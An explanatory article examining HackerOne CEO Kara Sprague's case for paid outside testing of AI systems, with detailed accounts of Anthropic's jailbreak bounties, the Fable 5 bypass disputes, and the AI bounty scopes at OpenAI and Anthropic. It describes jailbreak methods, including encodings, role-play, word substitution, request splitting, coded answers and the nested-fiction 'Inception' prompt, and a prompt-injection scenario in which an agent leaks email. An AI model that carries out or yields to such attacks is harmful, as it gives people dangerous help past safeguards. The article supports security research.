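# Kara Sprague on bug bounties for AI systems and AI lab jailbreak challenges

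## Who is Kara Sprague, and why does she want AI systems opened to paid outside testing?

Kara Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, a San Francisco company that runs bug bounties for other organizations. A bug bounty is a standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in a system, known in the trade as researchers or ethical hackers. Sprague argues that companies that build or deploy AI systems should open them to the same kind of testing. Her main example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and hosts its bounties on HackerOne. In February 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to break the safeguards on one of its models.

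She came to the job from enterprise software. HackerOne (2024) announced her appointment that September, and she took over from Marten Mickos on November 4. She had been chief product officer of F5, which sells products for delivering and securing applications. She ran a product business there with $1.3 billion in annual revenue. Earlier she held leadership roles at the consultancy McKinsey and engineering roles at Oracle and Hewlett-Packard.

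### How a bug bounty works

An online shop with a bug bounty, for example, publishes its reward amounts, its scope (the systems and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports or pays) and a few prohibitions, such as copying customers' data. A researcher notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up a stranger's invoice, and writes a report with the steps to reproduce the flaw. Someone at the shop or the bounty platform then triages the report, checking whether it is valid, new and serious. A second report of the same flaw usually earns nothing. If the report passes, the shop rates the flaw's severity, pays the researcher and repairs the flaw. Some organizations pay right after triage, while others wait until the repair is done.

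Triage takes a lot of labor. HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, according to the company's *Navigating the AI Wave*. The agents handle clear-cut cases, such as duplicates and spam, and human analysts take the harder ones. In 2026 the company also began to move researchers with a record of valid reports up the queue. Sprague conceded in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that this makes everyone else wait longer.

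### What counts as a flaw in an AI system

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Anthropic mentions a very simple one, typing the request in odd capitalization. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across many forbidden questions. For example, if a role-play script gets a model to answer ten different questions about chemical weapons, anyone who has the script can try an eleventh without any skill. Each program has its own test for "universal". In one bounty, Anthropic asked for attacks that consistently get past Claude's safety measures across many topics.

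Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants and an AI system takes as an instruction. For instance, an attacker might hide a line in a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's email. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the assistant also forwards the email. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but is normally the attacker in a jailbreak.

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system with permission, to find harmful behavior or security flaws. A company can use its own staff, hire a firm or offer a bounty. Sprague recounts in *AI Security vs. AI Safety* that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, brought in 21 researchers through HackerOne to attack image-generating features in contests with bounties. The article has no date but cites surveys that ran until August 2025.

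In the same article, she distinguishes safety, which concerns what an AI system might do to people, from security, which concerns what attackers might do to the system. A safety report shows that a model can produce harmful content or behavior, such as instructions for making a bomb. Reports that an attacker can steal the model or corrupt the data behind it fall under security because they show a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The two categories overlap. Sprague lists "revealing sensitive information" under safety, but a leak of private data is also a breach of confidentiality, which she lists under security.

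### Two subjects in her interviews

Sprague discusses two different questions about AI and bounties, often in the same interview. One is who should attack AI systems to test them. The other is whether human researchers still have a job when AI is used to find bugs in ordinary software. Evidence about researchers' jobs is little help in deciding who should test AI systems.

Sprague's main text on AI as the target of testing is *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*, an undated article on HackerOne's website. Mid-2025 is a reasonable guess for its date, because she looks back on the February 2025 challenge and advertises a new HackerOne ebook, *Securing the Future of AI*, which the reseller Carahsoft lists with an image file named July 11, 2025. Sprague praises Anthropic for turning to outside hackers and writes that its challenge "proved the value of outside-in testing to validate safety claims".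 She adds that security experts are scarce, so few companies can hire enough of them to do this testing in-house.

In January 2026, Sprague promoted a safe harbor for AI research, which is an organization's promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith under its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March, she called for continuous testing of AI systems, arguing that every model update or new data connection changes what an attacker can exploit.

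Sprague's emphasis had shifted by May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In an interview McKinsey published that month, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she begins with the growing number of AI systems open to attack, but nearly everything after that concerns AI finding bugs in ordinary software and companies failing to fix them fast enough. She said reports on HackerOne had risen 76 percent in a year, while the share of valid ones held steady.

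Her Infosecurity Magazine piece of July 31, 2026 has the fullest version of her reasoning about independence, blind spots and variety. All of that reasoning is about AI writing code, reviewing it and searching it for bugs. The piece has only one sentence about AI systems as targets of testing. Sprague (2026) returned to AI as a bug finder in *AI floods security teams with findings*, a September article for TechRadar. On November 3, Zorz (2026) interviewed her for Help Net Security in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* and asked whether paying a crowd of people was becoming a legacy approach. She answered that AI strengthens the crowd, although routine findings will earn less.

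Sprague's best examples of AI systems under test come from 2025, but she made her best arguments in 2026, when she was mostly discussing something else. A full case for bounties on AI systems has to combine those examples and arguments.

### The argument, step by step

Sprague's argument is roughly that each AI deployment adds something to attack, and a developer's check on its own work is not independent. Adding more AI checkers won't fix this, because models trained on similar data miss similar things. Different people attack in different ways, so developers should pay many outsiders to test their systems.

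The claim that exposure is growing is the easiest to accept, and HackerOne has figures for it. HackerOne (2026) surveyed more than 300 security leaders, of whom 94 percent ran more AI systems than a year before and 84 percent reported at least one AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. The company's headline number is that 89 percent of organizations that test too few of their AI systems reported attacks or vulnerabilities, but this is only five points above the figure for all respondents. Organizations that test nearly all their AI systems were 16 percent less likely to report an incident, and HackerOne concludes that wider testing lowers the risk. A one-time survey can't establish that, because companies with a great many AI systems may both test a smaller share of them and attract more attacks.

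Counts of reports need similar care because they rise as more programs include AI. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years while valid AI vulnerability reports rose 222 percent. If both figures cover the same period, reports per program rose by about 60 percent. In an earlier HackerOne report, covered in BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*, the number of AI programs grew by 270 percent, and Sprague put the growth in AI vulnerabilities at more than 200 percent. By those figures, vulnerabilities may only have kept pace with programs. More deployed AI still means more to attack, but the totals are a poor measure of how vulnerable a typical AI system is.

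Sprague holds that whoever does the work should not also check it. Her example in July was a model that writes, reviews and approves code, and so tends to agree with itself. An AI developer testing its own model is in a different position, because its staff are not the model and can use methods the model had no part in. Their testing can still go wrong because they know which attacks they built the defenses against and try those first, and because they have a launch date. Sprague comes closer to this problem in *The New Security Advantage*, an undated HackerOne article, where she writes of an "internal echo chamber" that outsiders disrupt. She cites a survey in which 84 percent of security chiefs called crowdsourced testing effective at finding vulnerabilities in AI systems. That is customers' opinion, and she gives no example of a flaw that insiders missed.

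Academic work on AI itself supports this step better. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a paper by 34 authors whose title begins "In House Evaluation Is Not Enough". Like Sprague, they want developers to offer bounties for AI flaws. They also want legal protection for researchers, a standard report form and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. A bounty alone gives only part of the independence they want, because the developer still writes the rules and decides what to pay for.

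Independence alone doesn't require paying people, either. Sprague counts "a different model, a different method or a different mind" as an independent check, so Anthropic could meet that standard by having a competitor's model attack Claude. Her argument for using human researchers also depends on the claim about shared blind spots.

That claim is plausible, but the evidence for it here is thin. Sprague writes of a frontier model, "Run one a hundred times and you get variations of one kind." PentesterLab (2026), summarizing an Anthropic article on groups of AI agents, warns that such agents converge too easily and can make the same mistake at scale, like "30 copies of the same person confidently agreeing with themselves". But in *How AI Increases the Load on Security Teams*, a developer describes two agents running on the same popular model, one writing code and the other reviewing it, that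 disagreed over whether the code had a flaw. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that giving copies of a model different jobs can produce some disagreement. Testing the claim would require knowing how often different companies' models miss the same flaw, and Sprague doesn't give that figure.

This is also where an argument about AI as a bug finder is hardest to apply to AI as the target. It does apply if developers rely on models to attack their own models, since an attacking Claude might overlook what a defending Claude overlooks. Sprague does not discuss another consequence. If models trained on similar data share weaknesses, a jailbreak that works on one may work on its rivals. Longpre and Appel complain that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects others too. Shared weaknesses are therefore a reason to pass findings between companies, which a private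 bounty at one company does not do.

Her examples of human variety come mostly from business software, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or an approval they can bypass. Finding these flaws requires understanding how the company works. Talking a chatbot past its safeguards takes other skills, so the examples don't transfer directly. They fit better where an AI agent issues the refunds itself. For jailbreaks, her evidence is the range of techniques used in the Anthropic challenge, from encoded prompts to role-play.

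Sprague also told McKinsey that nearly 90 percent of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models in their work, which is in tension with the variety claim. If they rely on the same few models, the crowd takes on some of the blind spots it is supposed to make up for. The extent of the problem depends on whether researchers use the models to generate ideas or only to carry out their own, and the 90 percent figure does not separate the two uses.

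Sprague is less sure than she was about how long people will keep their edge over AI. In CRN Asia's *HackerOne CEO*, a 2025 interview, she expected ethical hackers to stay central "even on a 10-year horizon". By November 2026, she would not say how long. Her newer answer is easier to defend, and it makes the case for human testers depend on what models can do at the time.

Sprague also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. HackerOne sells bounty hosting and AI red teaming, and its sales page *AI Security & Safety* presents Anthropic and Snap, the two companies she holds up as models in her articles, as satisfied customers. HackerOne is also a customer of Anthropic. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* says that HackerOne's triage assistant, Hai, runs on Claude, but not whether Hai handles reports about Claude. If it does, a Claude model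 is helping to judge flaws in Claude, which is hard to reconcile with Sprague's own principle. HackerOne also offers automated testing through a service that combines AI agents and human experts. When the service launched, researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their reports. SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* reports that Sprague denied it.

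Her best defense is that none of this makes her argument wrong, and anyone can check it against the programs' results. Anthropic has published results from its challenge. If paid outsiders broke defenses that had withstood the company's own tests, and did so in several different ways, then her claims about independence and variety hold for AI systems, whoever profits. If the outsiders mostly repeated attacks the company already knew, only her practical argument about scarce staff remains.

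## What happened when Anthropic paid people to jailbreak Claude?

Most of Anthropic's jailbreak bounties have tested Constitutional Classifiers, a set of AI models that act as filters for Claude. In the first version, one filter checks what the user types and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. If either filter rates the text as too harmful, the user gets no answer or only part of one.

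The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. To train the filters, Anthropic has a model without safety training write large numbers of requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. It then translates and rewords them, and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new danger comes up, the company can add a rule and generate new examples.

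Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because, it argues, a novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to nearly every question along the way. The process takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so one lucky answer is not much use. Anthropic's tests therefore check whether a single strategy can get all the answers.

### The private program of 2024

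Anthropic published *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a call for applicants to the first test, in August 2024, three months before Sprague took over at HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Anthropic counts 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the filters at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000.

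An AI grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would write, and passed answers with at least half as much detail. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the program, it also told them which answers in a report had passed and let them revise the report once.

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When Anthropic required full detail instead of half, no report had more than five passing answers, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic says participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, which is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720. The estimate relies partly on hours participants reported themselves, so it may be too high.

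The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for a commercial product. Its resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about the filters Anthropic later deployed, which had to let nearly all of that traffic through.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug in the software around the filter. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but Claude kept sending up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words. Sprague does not use this case, though it is a good example of outsiders finding something the developer had overlooked. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader rather than defeating the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points through their length.

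### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then built a less strict version of the filters. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 4.4 percent got past the new filters, compared with 86 percent when Claude had no filters. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic therefore knew that some attacks got through, but not whether a person could develop one strategy that worked on a whole list of questions.

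On February 3, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demo ran for a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on February 5 it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal, by the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline because he had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and make real changes for some others. The other two entrants, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition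 of universal. All four entrants received money. The prizes may have helped, but the winners also had most of a week to practice, and it's impossible to tell from the results how much each mattered.

The most successful techniques were ciphers and other encodings, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection. None was a new kind of attack. Participants in the private program had used encodings and role-play, and Anthropic had trained its filters on disguised text. The demo showed that skilled people could still make these methods work across all eight questions, which the automated test had not shown. The demo is weaker evidence for Sprague's claim about blind spots, because Anthropic knew about these kinds of attack and had tried to stop them.

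It is uncertain how many people took part. Anthropic writes that 339 people attempted to jailbreak the system, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* repeats that number. However, Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of users who passed the first question. Both can be true only if everyone who tried passed that question. More likely, 339 leaves out the people who failed it. Four successes out of 339 would then be the success rate among people who had already beaten the filters once.

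Anthropic also reports more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. If all of that came from the 339 participants, they averaged about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats each.

Claude graded the submissions and made some mistakes because it sometimes refused to look at the material. This happened with about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on question four. Anthropic calculated that 0.26 percent of all submissions would have had a different result on a proper rerun. Most users submitted again. Two people had passed question seven but not question eight, so Anthropic regraded their attempts, and the number of winners stayed at four.

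The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants right away whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filters and retrain the filters against a new attack.

Only the public demo produced a universal jailbreak, but it differed from the private test in more than who took part. The invited testers faced a much stricter prototype, had ten questions instead of eight, and got far less feedback. Any of these differences could explain the result.

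### Sprague's account of the challenge

Sprague writes that the challenge "surfaced high-impact issues in reinforcement learning environments". A reinforcement learning environment is a set of practice tasks in which a model earns rewards during training. The challenge involved no training, only people typing prompts to a finished model to try to get past its filters. Neither Anthropic's published results nor HackerOne's own article about the challenge mentions reinforcement learning environments, and nothing else on the public record supports the claim. Sprague may know of an unpublished finding, or she may have confused the challenge with other work.

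The four techniques Sprague lists are the ones Anthropic reported. Her description of the challenge as "an early public test of its kind" is fair for Anthropic, whose previous jailbreak bounties were by invitation only. She names no tests at other companies, so her article doesn't show how early the challenge was for the industry.

She also writes that Anthropic "didn't turn inward" to test its defenses, but the company ran its own tests before the demo. The outside firms Haize Labs and Gray Swan attacked other prototypes, as did the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. She concludes that outside testing proved its value in validating safety claims, but the demo was valuable largely because it exposed a limit of the defense. Anthropic published the universal jailbreak three days after the demo closed, and the public would have learned much less from a company less willing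 to do that.

### From May 2025 to Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's next programs were invite-only again. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a program that ended on May 18. Four days later, it moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4.

The results probably appear in the January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++, the next generation of the filters. In it, Anthropic reports on paid attacks against the same two models, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, and thanks HackerOne for its support. It does not link the figures to the May programs by name, so the match is an inference.

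Testers had eight questions in each round. The paper calls an attack high-risk if, on six or more of them, it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Filters tested | Model behind them | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter reading both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
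| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is better evidence for bounties than the challenge Sprague cites. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Anthropic traced the failures to two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and have Claude reassemble them. They could also have Claude answer in coded language that looked harmless to a filter without access to the question.

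These attacks made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32 percent with another. Because the size of the drop varied, a better attack might reduce Claude's capability less.

Anthropic's main fix was to have one filter read the question and answer together. This fix is the closest thing to support for Sprague's statement that the challenge led to stronger guardrails, because coded answers closely resemble the word substitutions from the February demo. The paper credits "additional testing" but doesn't specify how much the demo contributed.

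The final version adds a first check, called a probe, that takes little computation and reads Claude's internal activity while Claude writes. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger filter. Anthropic says the system adds about 1 percent to the computing required, down from 23.7 percent for the original filters. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak.

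That last result is only weak evidence that the final filters were better than the oldest ones in the table. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest filters. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 on average, and would produce none about one time in three by luck alone. The three newer versions taken together are stronger evidence, with eight high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the oldest filters. These calculations assume every attempt was equally likely to succeed, which is a simplification because the testers, questions and rewards changed between rounds.

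A bounty can also miss a universal jailbreak. No participant found one for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but Anthropic says in a footnote that expert testers outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Claude Fable 5 and the bypass claims

By June 2026, Anthropic was also worried about hacking. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, has filters that flag dangerous requests in cybersecurity, as well as in biology and chemistry, and route them to an older model. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bounty on the cybersecurity filters. It reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific task.

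Anthropic acknowledged that the filters might be breakable. Its launch post said that the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model, and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepted the claim and wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction had not lasted a week, but he offered no evidence of his own.

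Anthropic disagreed, telling SecurityWeek that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate filters (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Talking a model out of its refusals usually does, but that alone would not win a bounty for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was also judging an attack on its own product. Unlike the February 2025 demo, this dispute had no fixed list of questions or grader, so the screenshots aren't enough to determine whether Pliny got any seriously dangerous help.

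A second claim had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

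Anthropic later tested weaker models, including rivals' models, on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. These results support Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak.

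The Amazon finding supports the case for outside testing, but it did not come from the bounty. Sprague's argument depends on both outsiders and a crowd working for rewards, but here outsiders employed by another company were enough. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

A rival bounty program, 0DIN, says it already had 11 working jailbreaks for the model. It has a commercial reason to advertise that number, and the count doesn't show how much harm the jailbreaks would allow. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top grade on a new severity scale. That is a different standard from finding no universal jailbreak.

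### What an unclaimed prize shows

When nobody wins a bounty, participants reported nothing that met its definition for the reward offered and in the time they had. This makes an easy universal jailbreak less likely, especially if the participants were skilled and the reward was worth their time. We learn less about narrow jailbreaks, or about attackers who have better tools or would rather keep a method to themselves.

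The 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 was a short search. The February 2025 demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's filters had been just as easy to beat, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found no universal jailbreak about three times out of four. This is a rough estimate because the two tests covered different subjects, but the bounty alone is not enough to show that Fable 5 was safer than the system people broke in 2025.

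A bounty on a filter also can't show whether the company runs the filter everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

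Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts using an AI reviewer, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming, which is some reassurance about what people did with the access. Anthropic was paying outsiders to attack its filters during the same period, but they could not have discovered the gap because the version of Claude they were testing had its filters on.

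## Which AI failures do bounty programs accept, and are the people who report them protected?

Sprague cites Snap as a company that takes both safety and security seriously. Snap ran separate tests for each, which makes sense because a researcher has to prove different things in the two cases.

At the online shop with the exposed invoices, anyone can repeat the researcher's steps and see the same invoice. Nobody will argue that strangers should see it, and a programmer can eliminate the flaw by adding the missing permission check.

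A harmful answer from a chatbot is harder to reproduce, because chatbots pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. If a jailbreak works 30 percent of the time and a triager tries it three times, all three attempts will fail about a third of the time, and the report will look false.

Someone also has to decide whether the answer was harmful, which depends on the company's policy. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic judged that the genuine Fable 5 answers in Pliny's screenshots offered no meaningful help with real harm. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had gotten truly dangerous content past its safeguards. Another expert could judge the same answers differently. Anthropic writes that there is "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

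Repairs are also less certain, because a company usually trains the model or its filters further, which makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, the new filter Anthropic introduced after the Amazon report did not block every attempt.

Prompt injection has features of both. Leaking someone's email is plainly a breach of confidentiality, but the text planted to cause the leak may work only some of the time. A program that accepts such reports has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify.

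### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept

Anthropic runs a public bounty on HackerOne for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its rules of May 7, 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people to email those to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and offers no reward for these reports. Also on May 7, it closed an older disclosure program that had ruled out adversarial testing of its models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through separate programs, most of which are by invitation.

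By contrast, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, alongside its Security Bug Bounty. The new program accepts reports of real risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff can move reports between the programs, so researchers don't have to guess which one is right.

Much of the Safety Bug Bounty concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web. It also covers leaks of proprietary information, including how OpenAI's models reason, and ways around account controls such as bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as answers from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that pose a biological risk.

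OpenAI accepts a report that text planted in a web page can make an agent forward its user's email, as long as the attack works at least half the time.

At Anthropic, the outcome depends on how the leak happens. Anthropic accepts reports of planted text that gets Claude Code, its programming agent, to run a command without asking the user's permission. But it warns that it will probably close these reports as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. If the text instead gets Claude to misuse a tool it already has permission to use, Anthropic could treat the leak as either a security breach or an issue with "model content and responses". The rules do not mention prompt injection, so the researcher can't be sure in advance which it will be.

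Neither public program pays for prompts that make a chatbot rude. OpenAI's examples of what it won't pay for include rude language and information that anyone could easily find with a search engine.

| What the researcher reports | Anthropic's public bounty | OpenAI's public bounties |
|---|---|---|
| A website flaw shows one user's chats to another | In scope | In scope for the security program |
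| Planted text makes an agent leak email | Depends on how the leak happens | In scope if it works at least half the time |
| A jailbreak gets help with a biological weapon | Out of scope; email or a separate program | Out of scope; private campaigns |
| A prompt makes a chatbot rude | Out of scope | Out of scope |

OpenAI's 50 percent rule gives researchers a clear target, but it measures how reliably an attack works without accounting for how much harm it could do. Planted text that works one time in ten would fail the rule, yet on a page that 10,000 agents read, it could expose about 1,000 people's email.

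OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many times a researcher or triager should try an attack. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40 percent would reach the threshold by luck more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would miss it about one time in six. More attempts would make both errors less likely.

Both companies have good reasons to exclude reports of rude chatbots. Almost anyone can produce an example, and thousands of such reports would make the serious ones hard to find. In keeping with this reasoning, OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and a specific step would fix it.

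The exception is less useful for serious problems that have no simple fix. For example, a chatbot might regularly recommend a dangerous dose of a common drug. No attacker is involved, and fixing the problem may take a long round of retraining. OpenAI might pay for that report at its discretion, while under Anthropic's rules the researcher would send it to the email address. Sprague cites Snap as a good example of testing for both safety and security, but the standing public bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly for findings that resemble ordinary security flaws.

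### A jailbreak that Anthropic had marked "resolved"

A complaint from December 2026 suggests that a jailbreak reported without a bounty can go unfixed. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports that a researcher found seven ways to jailbreak large language models, two of which worked on Claude. The models gave him recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. He reported the two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, he tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says the company did not answer his messages.

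The site links to an IEEE Spectrum article by the researcher Dave Kuszmar. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarized that article in July, months before the new test, so the account of the test itself is secondhand.

The jailbreak is called Inception. An earlier report, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes one with the same name and credits it to the same researcher, whose name it spells slightly differently. The center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the affected companies.

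A person using Inception asks the AI to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first in which the AI has no safety rules, and keeps asking questions within the second. Nearly the same wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This is good evidence that different companies' models can share a weakness, which Sprague's argument about blind spots implies but her examples don't show.

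The CERT Coordination Center called the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that the number of affected services raised the risk. It notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025 and had received no statement from the company by late April. The Chinese developer DeepSeek responded that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The center's note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" in one place and among the affected services in another. The entries are consistent if the first refers to security flaws and the second to harmful answers.

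If this is the same jailbreak, Anthropic had known about it for well over a year when the researcher tried it again. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to his complaint. One innocent explanation is that "resolved" meant the prompts failed on the models of the time, and a later model brought the weakness back. A single success also doesn't show how often the prompts work. Software companies rerun old tests before each release to catch bugs that have returned, and an AI developer can do the same with old jailbreaks.

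If the researcher's account is right, the lack of an answer is harder to excuse. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks sent by email.

### The legal risk of testing AI

Researchers also have to consider whether a company might sue them. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under that law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, welcomed the policy but said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

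The gap comes from the difference between safety and security. Checking whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb is a safety test, not a search for a security flaw in the usual sense, and it may break the developer's terms of service. People in an invitation-only program have the company's permission to run such tests, so the uncertainty mainly affects those who test without an invitation.

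In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The promise about accounts matters because banning a user is much quicker and cheaper than suing one. A researcher's jailbreak attempts also look much like an attacker's, so a company that looks for attackers will sometimes ban researchers by mistake.

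### HackerOne's safe harbor, term by term

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized activity. This also helps researchers legally, because liability under the anti-hacking law depends on whether access was authorized.

The company also agrees not to take legal action over such research and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. Without an exemption, a rule against bypassing safeguards could forbid the test the company wants. HackerOne's announcement doesn't specify how limited the exemptions are or mention account suspensions, though an exemption might prevent some suspensions.

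Finally, the company agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over research it authorized. The announcement does not specify what that support includes. Paying for a lawyer would help a researcher far more than a letter confirming that the company authorized the test.

The safe harbor covers jailbreak research. HackerOne's guidance for its customers lists attempts to get around safety measures among the protected kinds of testing, along with probing a model's behavior and looking for unintended outputs. Adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope, according to the guidance, so a company can promise not to sue someone over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it.

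In the announcement, Sprague and Cohen made different arguments for the safe harbor. Sprague said, "If AI systems aren't tested under real-world conditions, trust erodes quickly." She gave no evidence for this, and it is a reason to test AI systems, not specifically to give testers legal protection. Testing can also reduce trust when it reveals something alarming, although in that case people may have trusted the system too much.

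Cohen argued more narrowly that companies want people to test their AI systems, but researchers need to know that doing the right thing won't put them at risk. This is a better argument for a safe harbor because clearer terms could solve the problem she identified. HackerOne gave no figures on how many researchers had avoided AI testing out of legal fear, so the size of that problem is unknown.

### Where the protection stops

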